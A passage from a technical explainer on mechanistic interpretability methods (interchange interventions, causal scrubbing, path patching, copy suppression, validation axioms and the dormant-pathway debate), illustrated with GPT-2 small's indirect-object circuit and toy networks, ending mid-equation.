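The carry results were poor. Under the hypothesis, a model adding 17 and 25 carries a 1 from the units to the tens. Replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Half of the test pairs were random, and the swap should change the answer in about half of those. It should change the answer in all of the other pairs, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Llama results as faint signs of success and the results for the smaller Gemma-2 model as no better than chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable or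 may represent it non-linearly.

The benchmark also includes the S-inhibition heads, which steer head 9.9 away from "John" in the indirect object task. These heads could signal which name to avoid, or the position of that name. Wang and colleagues had found both signals but had not tied each to its own part of the heads' outputs. Mueller and colleagues wrote a program that predicts GPT-2 small's logit difference from the two signals and measured its squared error after swaps. The best assignment of whole heads gave the position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 (error 2.45) and the name to head 8.10 (error 2.82). DAS reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The signals are at least partly separable, but an error of 2.2 means the program is typically off by about 1.5 logits, so it is only a rough account of what the heads do.

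More flexible searches have since raised some of the benchmark's scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, the team's simpler version raised the average for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%, but it scored 53% for the carry, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive search can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, which was already a problem with probes. The higher scores therefore need further checks before they count as better evidence about the model.

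### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test how the answer should change. Causal scrubbing tests which replacements should leave it alone. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. For the sum, suppose the hypothesis is that *z* carries *a* + *b*, another component *w* carries *c*, and nothing else matters. To scrub a run on 2 + 3 + 4, the algorithm makes these replacements:

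- *z* takes its activation from a random prompt where *a* + *b* is also 5, such as 1 + 4 + 8.
- *w* takes its activation from a random prompt where *c* is also 4, such as 7 + 0 + 4.
- Everything else takes its activations from a random prompt, such as 9 + 2 + 6.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 9. In a deeper network, the algorithm works back from the output to the input and makes such replacements at every step, so one run can combine activations from dozens of prompts.

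Redwood Research scored a hypothesis by the share of the model's performance it recovered, where 100% is the ordinary model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. One test used a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The full hypothesis, which also specified where each head gets its information, recovered 72% of the performance. Versions that left out some of these details recovered 84% and 88%.

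Another test began with the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The head attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies it. This hypothesis recovered only 35% because it omitted real parts of the mechanism. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis to let the head match on three consecutive tokens, let more information from the first layer reach it, and account separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens.

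A high score means that, on the chosen data, the model doesn't need the information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The hypothesis's labels may still be wrong. If *b* were 3 in every prompt of the dataset, "*z* carries *a*" and "*z* carries *a* + *b*" would permit exactly the same replacements. A vague hypothesis also scores high easily, because it permits few replacements. As with faithfulness scores, a false hypothesis can score high if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

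A low score indicates that the hypothesis omits or misdescribes something the model relies on, but doesn't show what that is. Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. One of the developers later said they no longer knew whether such a score meant the explanation was mostly correct with minor gaps or basically wrong. The disappointing scores also contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability.

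### Moving an operation into another prompt

The swaps in the sum move a number between two prompts that ask for the same operation. Quirke tested whether a head's output could carry the operation itself. If a head holds the instruction "add", moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

He tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on five families of questions, covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. For selected attention heads, he collected evidence from ablation, probing, restoration in the same prompt and transfer to another prompt.

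Transfer needs controls because an activation from another prompt brings much more with it than the operation. Quirke compared each transfer with patches from other sources:

| Source of the patch | What it means if the score moves as much |
|---|---|
| A prompt with the same operation but different details | The patch carries the source prompt's general context |
| A prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The patch carries something tied to the answer |
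| The target prompt itself | Patching disturbs the model |
| A random vector of matching size | Any disturbance of that size has this effect |

He also required the model's preferred answer to change, so a small rise in one answer's probability didn't count as a transfer.

The clearest case is Qwen's time arithmetic, in questions such as what time it is a given number of hours before or after another time. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. The leading head, L0H0, seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation. After it was ablated, restoring its output over the second half of the prompt recovered 82% of the loss, but restoring it at the answer recovered only 6%. The model therefore needed this head while processing the question.

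Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than tripled its probability. In a control where the source and target prompts asked for the same operation, it rose by 1.338. The probabilities of unrelated answers in the same format also changed. The patch had carried over the source prompt's general context. Nothing in the result was specific to addition, though without the control the patch would have seemed to transfer addition successfully.

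Other heads that the model needed while processing the prompt also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and family | Head | Share of damage repaired | Result of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | Almost no change (+0.001) |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | Source's answer became less likely (−0.21) |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | Source's answer became slightly less likely (−0.02) |
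| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | Almost no change (+0.001) |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | A control moved the score at least as much |

These heads might maintain a general representation of the prompt that later layers depend on, but these experiments don't establish that either.

The results cover only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, with 25 questions per family, and the earlier transfer results lack full confidence intervals. The results also cover only attention heads, and MLPs, directions in the residual stream or groups of heads may hold an operation in a portable form. Quirke tested one residual-stream direction in Qwen, which separated addition from subtraction inside longer sums such as (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, by adding it while the model wrote its answer. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts to switch it each way, so the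 true rate is probably below 11%. For one of the two switches, however, the added vector had little effect of any kind on sums of this form. A similar test on Llama failed its validity checks, so it provides no evidence.

A negative result is also weak evidence unless the test can detect a transfer when one occurs. To check that his could, Quirke trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. One of them stored the operation in a compact form, and there his intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two didn't store the operation in that form, so they couldn't serve as a check. The method can therefore work on the residual stream of a toy model. He had no comparable success with attention heads in a large model, so his failed transfers don't prove that those heads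 carry no operation.

### Function vectors

Some internal states do transfer between prompts. Quirke cites Todd and colleagues (2024), who extracted states called function vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task and reused them in new prompts. Quirke made a function vector in Qwen by averaging activations over worked examples of a comparison task. When he added it to prompts that didn't specify what to do, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%.

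The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, and the success rate stayed at 0%. A function vector can therefore supply a missing instruction even when it can't override an explicit one. In most of Quirke's tests on attention heads, the target prompt already specified a different operation, which is the harder case. A claim that a state "transfers" should include what the target prompt already contained.

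The choice of measurement also matters for head 9.9. If a researcher patches its output from a sentence whose indirect object is Alice into the sentence about Mary and John, the head's direct contribution to Alice's logit will carry over almost automatically, because the model multiplies the same vector by the same unembedding matrix. It is more informative to measure whether the whole model's preference moves towards Alice once later heads and MLPs have responded. A patch from a differently worded sentence whose answer is also Mary would be a suitable control, and should leave Mary's lead over John roughly unchanged. A head that carries a name could move the logits towards that name without changing which name ranks first.

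## Computing a result versus passing it on

Suppose that patching in head 9.9's output from a sentence about Alice shifts the model's preference towards Alice. The head's output then carries a name that the model uses, but the head might only be relaying an answer from an earlier component. Ablation and patching can't show whether the head computed the answer or passed it on, because they change a component's output without testing how the component produced it.

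### A multiplier and a wire

Suppose a network computes *a* × *b* + *c*. Component P multiplies *a* and *b*, component R copies P's output to where the last layer reads it, and the last layer adds *c*. The base prompt is 2 × 3 + 4, which equals 10. The source prompt is 6 × 5 + 1, which equals 31.

| Intervention on the base prompt | Answer if applied to P | Answer if applied to R |
|---|---|---|
| Set the output to zero | 4 | 4 |
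| Set the output to 20.25, the average product of two random digits | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| Patch in the output from the source prompt | 34 | 34 |

The two columns would match for any replacement value because R receives whatever value is imposed on P unchanged, so testing more prompts wouldn't distinguish the two components. An interchange intervention that sets the product to 30 should give 30 + 4 = 34, and it does so at both P and R. A researcher who tested only R would therefore have as much evidence that R multiplies as that P multiplies.

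The components do respond differently to their inputs. If *a* rises from 2 to 6, P's output rises from 6 to 18. If a researcher makes the same change but holds P's output at 6, R still outputs 6.

*Causal Evidence* recommends combining interventions with an analysis of the weights. Ablation and patching both depend on the assumption that changing one component isolates its contribution, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a method that doesn't depend on it.

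### Varying the inputs one path at a time

In a real network, a component's inputs arrive by many routes. Path patching, which identified the name movers by their direct effect on the logits, can also isolate one route into a head. For example, a researcher could test how S-inhibition head 8.6 affects head 9.9 through 9.9's query:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on the matching three-name prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
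2. Run the ordinary prompt again, with head 8.6's output taken from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its ordinary output, but let the MLPs and rescaling steps recompute.
3. During this run, calculate the query that head 9.9 would form at the last token, and store it.
4. Run the ordinary prompt once more with only that query replaced. Let everything after it recompute, and record the result.

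The same procedure works for a head's keys and values. Wang and colleagues recorded the model's logit difference in step 4, which measures how much the route matters. To test what head 9.9 does with its input, a researcher should also record the head's output and compare it with the claim's prediction.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They illustrate it with a two-layer network in which each layer adds its result to its input:

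$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output, and each appearance can take a different value. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, and the original input is 1.

| What receives a new input of 2 | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, then 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ | 25 + 3 = 28 |
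| $f_0$, wherever its output goes | 25 + 5 = 30 |
| Every path | 36 + 6 = 42 |

Ordinary patching of $f_0$ gives 30, which combines its effect on $f_1$ with its direct contribution to the output. Path patching separates them.

Path patching can test a claim about an operation, because the claim implies which inputs should matter, but finding the paths that matter doesn't reveal the operation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such claims for two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Their score is 100% if restricting the heads to the claimed inputs leaves the loss on every token unchanged, and 0% if the restriction does as much damage as treating the heads as irrelevant.

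If an induction head copies the token it attends to, its value vector should depend only on that token. This hypothesis scored 64.1% when the value could use only the direct connection from the token, and 86.2% when it could also include what first-layer heads had computed from the same token. Most of what these heads copied therefore came from the attended token, and little came from information the first layer had gathered elsewhere.

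The account of where the heads attend did less well, scoring only 48.6% with the corresponding restrictions on values, queries and keys together. Letting the heads match on several recent tokens raised the score to 55.2%, and also helped in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing of induction heads. The researchers then looked for tokens on which the restricted model did worse, and found repeated names such as "Newport". They concluded that one of the heads also attends to words that tend to recur, whatever precedes them. Allowing for this raised the score to 73.5%. The head apparently copies in both cases but uses two different rules to choose what to copy.

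The choice of alternative input also determines which operation a test can detect. In another experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, but substituting another number barely changed it, to 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. These results fit the researchers' suggestion that the heads help recognise that the token is a number, but give little reason to think that the heads pass on which number it is.

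### Comparing the result before and after the component

If a component computes a result, the result should have a causal effect of its own after the component but not before it. In the multiplication network, swapping both *a* and *b* before P also changes the answer to 34, so a test to locate the multiplication has to separate the effect of the product from the effects of its factors.

The prompts 3 × 4 + 1 and 2 × 6 + 1 have the same product. Swapping their activations after P leaves the answer at 13. Before P, replacing only the activation for 3 with the one for 2 changes the answer from 13 to 9. The network therefore uses the separate factors before P and only their product after it. The product has the same effect before and after R, which shows that R relays it.

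To test whether an attention head computes a result, a researcher has to check whether the result was already present at any position the head reads from. If the head only moves a finished result to the last token, a researcher who checked only that token would mistake the head for the place where the model computes the result.

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, the position to avoid and the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that the heads relay the position signal from earlier duplicate token and induction heads. They patched the earlier heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, which reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Most of the position signal's effect can therefore be traced to the earlier heads. Patching the earlier heads with outputs from sentences with different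 names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall, so the name signal must come mostly from elsewhere.

The swap of S-inhibition signals that reversed the model's preference also provides evidence about head 9.9, because Wang and colleagues varied the two signals both separately and together. The table shows the model's logit difference, Mary minus John.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
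|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The middle row is the most informative because the patched outputs came from sentences about other people, so they couldn't contain "Mary" or "John" as a finished answer. The model still ranked Mary above John when the position signal was unchanged, and switched to John when it was reversed. If the answer "Mary" had reached the name movers by some other route, the patch should have left it in place and the model should not have switched.

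This is strong evidence that the S-inhibition heads supply a pointer and later components supply the name. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and head 9.9 is in layer 9, so few components between them could convert the pointer into a finished answer. As with the full swap, though, the scores are for the whole model, not head 9.9 alone.

### Reading the operation from the weights

Weights can show how a component would transform an input. For an attention head, they yield a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending fully to one token would change the logit of another, or of the same token on the diagonal. A head that copies should raise the logit of the token it attends to, so the largest entries should lie on the diagonal. The copy score for head 9.9 is a version of this test restricted to names. The same test, with the sign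 of the head's output reversed, gave the two negative name movers a score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, extended the analysis to the whole vocabulary for one of these negative heads, head 10.7. They claim that its main role has three steps, illustrated by the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
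2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

The weights support the last step for most of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token would put it among the ten whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On ordinary web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

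To test the second step, McDougall and colleagues calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was the same token in the text. But GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to encode tokens and to score predictions, so the head might simply match similar vectors. As a control, they replaced the prediction with the encoding of a token the model had just read. The match was much weaker, which suggests the head responds specifically to predictions.

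These calculations use idealised inputs, which leave out part of what the head matches on. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's real keys to the idealised form, its attention to the tokens that mattered fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

An intervention by McDougall and colleagues supports the link between the first two steps. On the indirect object task, the name movers predict Mary before head 10.7 runs. The researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to head 10.7's input with its value from a three-name prompt. Head 10.7 then gave Mary, on average, only 0.08 more of its attention than John, so its usual preference for Mary depends on the name movers' output.

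### Replacing a head with its claimed function

The most demanding test is to replace the component with a program that performs the claimed function. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* calls this a soft intervention, because it changes the rule that produces a value instead of fixing the value. Sharkey and colleagues cite an early example from an image network, in which researchers replaced parts of a curve detector with simple handmade versions.

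McDougall and colleagues used a partial version of this test. They kept head 10.7 in place but deleted everything in its direct contribution to the logits that the claim says is unimportant. Most of the head's effect on the model's loss takes this direct route. The ablation has two parts:

- For each token that the head attends to, keep only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit.
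- Keep contributions only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replace the rest with averages.

On "All's fair in love and", this would preserve the suppression of "love" and little else. They measured the remaining effect with the KL divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge:

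$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{claimed operation kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head's direct effect averaged out}}}$$

Both divergences are measured from the intact model and averaged over web text. The table gives the main result and some variants.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Write only the claimed suppression | 81.1% |
| Use only strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
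| Both | 76.9% |
| Recalculate attention from the model's prediction of each token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and two fitted numbers for each vocabulary token | 61% |

The 76.9% figure is unusually high for a claim about ordinary text rather than a narrow task. But the test keeps the head's attention to the permitted tokens, so a high score doesn't require predicting how strongly the head will respond. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when the head suppresses a word or by how much. The tests in the last two rows examine this more directly. They leave what the head writes unchanged, and the score still falls to 25%, or 61% after fitting.

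In 39 of the fitted version's 57 largest failures, the model gave a capitalised word the most attention. McDougall and colleagues therefore think the fitted version misses some cases of copy suppression, and that the head isn't doing a wholly different job in them.

The ablation explained more of head 10.7's effect (76.9%) than of any other head's in layers 9 to 11. But many of the other heads scored above 50%, and most of them aren't known to suppress copies. The 76.9% score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

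The result also depends on the measure. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss on each token. Helpful and harmful changes can cancel in the average but not in the absolute measure, and head 10.7 hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in the probability of an unlikely token, even if that token is correct.

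McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a group of related tokens, not only the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The signal that head 10.7 reads is also only partly understood. On the indirect object task, the researchers split the name movers' outputs into a part that directly predicts Mary and a remainder. The remainder contributed slightly more to the head's preference for attending to Mary over John, but they don't know what it represents. The evidence is therefore stronger for what the head writes than for what makes it attend.

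### Four axioms for a whole interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general standard for descriptions of whole networks. An analyst divides the network into stages and writes a program with a matching step for each stage. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after stage *i* into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates the symbols back into activations.

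Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's state after stage *i*, $H_i(x)$ the program's state after its matching step, and $h_i$ that step alone. Let $S_i$ be the rest of the network and $t(x)$ its ordinary output. The axioms require each of these equations to hold on all but a small share ε of inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x) \\
\text{Component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))\big) \\
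\text{Prefix replaceability:}\quad & S_i\big(\gamma_i(H_i(x))\big) = t(x) \\
\text{Component replaceability:}\quad & S_i\big(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))))\big) = t(x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The equivalence axioms test whether the program predicts the network's internal states, and the replaceability axioms test whether the network's output stays the same when the program replaces part of the network. The component versions test one step on the network's real activations, while the prefix versions run the program from the start, so its errors can accumulate. If 20 steps each fail on 5% of inputs, the component versions alone can't rule out that every input fails at some step.

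The equivalence axioms can show that a component only passes on a result. Suppose someone claims that P passes on the two factors and R multiplies them. P outputs 12 for two different prompts, but its output would have to translate to "3 and 4" for one and "2 and 6" for the other. A function can't give two values for the same input, so prefix equivalence fails after P.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a list of ten conditions, such as "*x* or not *y*", on up to five variables. The model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all ten conditions, and it was right 99.76% of the time. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the text into conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer check the 32 possible assignments, and the output step answers yes if any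 of these neurons is active.

They compared two accounts of the neurons. In the simple account, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list meets all the conditions. The other account uses decision trees, which also allow a successful assignment to make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates of single components.

| Component and account | Internal state predicted wrongly | Output changed by replacement |
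|---|---|---|
| First layer, parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple account | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Output step | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The simple account is worse at predicting which neurons are active, but replacing the neurons with it changes fewer outputs, probably because it solves the task correctly. Any correct solver would agree with this model on about 99.76% of inputs, regardless of how the model's neurons work. A replacement that preserves the output may therefore show only that the replacement can do the task. The same problem arises when different algorithms produce the same outputs.

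The result also depended on how the researchers translated symbols back into activations. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 in the replacement. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of outputs with the simple account and up to 24.9% with the decision trees.

The result of an equivalence test also depends on how activations are translated into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues re-examined a published account of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The account passed all four axioms without an error when they treated intermediate states with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values after the second stage to one decimal place, the equivalence tests failed on essentially every input. The account captured the differences that affect the answer but didn't reproduce the intermediate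 values. Treating states as equal because of their later effects also makes an equivalence test less independent of the output.

### When a head both selects and copies

Copying is a simple computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that produces its value from the values of others. A component that relays its input fits this definition because its mechanism returns the input unchanged. The useful distinction is therefore whether one input already determines the result or the component has to combine several.

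Head 9.9 combines at least two inputs, since in the account that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises, the S-inhibition signal directs its attention and the text supplies the name. In simplified form, with only the position signal, the head should behave like this:

| Position to avoid | Names are Mary, John | Names are Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Mary | Alice |
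| First | John | Bob |

The head's output depends on both the position and the pair of names, so the head does more than pass on one finished result. But if a researcher fixes the head's attention on one position, the output depends only on the name there, and the head copies that name. Whether the head computes a result or relays one therefore depends on whether the claim treats the attention pattern as an input or as part of the head's operation.

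How much a head selects can also vary. With two names, a signal to avoid one leaves a single candidate, so the S-inhibition heads mostly determine the choice. In "When Mary, Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the same signal would leave both Mary and Alice. If head 9.9 consistently favoured one of them, path patching into its queries and keys could show whether the preference came from another component or from the head's own matching of queries to keys.

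## Whether an intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 small, the model still prefers "Mary" but computes this answer differently, probably because later heads respond to the loss. Patching carries a similar risk, because an edited model may produce the answer that a hypothesis predicts through a computation the unedited model never uses. The experiment then reveals little about the natural mechanism, which is the computation that the unedited model uses on ordinary inputs.

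Researchers who infer a natural mechanism from an intervention assume that the edited activations are ones the model could have produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often don't test this assumption, and that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Even a value copied from one real run into another can be unrealistic there, because the rest of the network still reflects the second run's prompt.

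### The dormant-pathway illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a component has two neurons. The first varies with the input but is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on later parts of the network. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every ordinary input. The activation is $(x, 0)$ on a base prompt with input $x$ and $(x', 0)$ on a source prompt with input $x'$. Copying the value of either neuron, or both, from source to base doesn't change the output.

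Now swap along the direction halfway between the two neurons, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. As in distributed alignment search (DAS), the edit changes the activation only along *v*:

$$h' = h_b + \big[v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big]\,v = (x, 0) + \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2}\right)$$

The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the prompts, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron, which can change the output.

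Makelov and colleagues complete the example by adding a third neuron that also equals *x* and giving the three neurons output weights of 0, 2 and 1. On an ordinary run, the output is therefore *x* and comes entirely from the third neuron. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Swapped from the source | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
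| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Intervening on either the halfway direction or the third neuron gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, so both would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. A search that scores candidates only by their outputs would therefore not favor the third neuron.

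Many directions in an MLP's activation space have no effect on its output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected in this way.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the signal that determines which name position the name movers avoid. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal among the neurons of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. The source and base prompts differed only in the order of the two names. A 100% reduction in the logit difference means the swap removed the model's average preference for the correct name.

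| Swapped at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Preferred name changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

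The MLP behaves like the first two neurons in the toy network. Swapping one direction has a large effect, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The MLP might instead hold two copies of the signal that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a successful search doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

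The evidence for the residual stream direction is much better. Everything that earlier layers have computed at the last token passes through the stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the edit. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The disconnected part is harder to define here because every part of the stream can affect at least one later component. The researchers removed only the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

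Dormant pathways may also explain why the fact-editing method ROME works at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's weight changes with edits along single directions in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the edits almost completely failed.

### The reply and what remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They expect a network's activations to vary in directions that later layers ignore, and see nothing wrong with including such directions in an explanation.

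The main objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look illusory. In the toy network, only the third neuron carries the input, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects the third neuron's direction.

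The 20% figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. Rescaling that vector to length 1 removes the loss, because the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation does this rescaling, but say it would make the loss even larger. Even with rescaling, the test fails in this network. Once the disconnected part is removed, the halfway direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so it gives 5 too. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine direction. The test can't separate the two directions in a network with a single output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the toy result doesn't show that the test fails there.

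Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Intervening on the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, while the model's accuracy on the task was 91.6%, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had already addressed this objection on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal. A component therefore matters if intervening on it consistently removes almost half of the logit difference, even if that intervention alone rarely changes the answer.

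The two groups agree that such directions will be common in MLPs between communicating components, but they disagree about what a successful swap along one of them means. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer lets the halfway direction take the third neuron's place. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

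Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. The MLP direction can influence which name GPT-2 prefers. But the results don't support the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to convey the order of the names, because swapping the MLP's whole activation between two real prompts doesn't transfer the order. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly distinguishes a causal claim about the manipulation, which a well-controlled edit supports, from an explanation of the unmodified computation, which requires further evidence, such as tests of alternative pathways.

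### Why swaps produce unnatural activations

Swaps can produce unnatural activations even when every activation value comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues show this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the disc's centre, one run gives (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*). Taking the first coordinate from one run and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc.

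They then prove a general version. If no swap of coordinates ever leaves the natural region, the region must contain every combination of values that the neurons take individually. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural activation with the right first value, then replacing its second value with one from another natural activation, then its third, and so on, and every step stays in the region. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Real neurons are often correlated, so some swaps will produce combinations that never occur naturally. The same argument applies to swaps along learned directions, which are coordinates on rotated axes. This argument doesn't establish how many swaps leave the region in a particular experiment, or how far they go.

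Grant and colleagues measured this in language models by comparing natural and edited activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The researchers stress that this difference alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

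A researcher who changes a sparse autoencoder feature can avoid one source of damage by keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the edited activation may still lie outside the distribution the model normally produces.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation matters only if it undermines the claim under test. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim about some later computation ψ if it never changes what ψ produces. For a set *X* of activations, the changes with this property are

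$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\,\}$$

A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs, and thereby undermines the claim. In their worked example, three units read four numbers and a positive total means class A:

$$
\begin{aligned}
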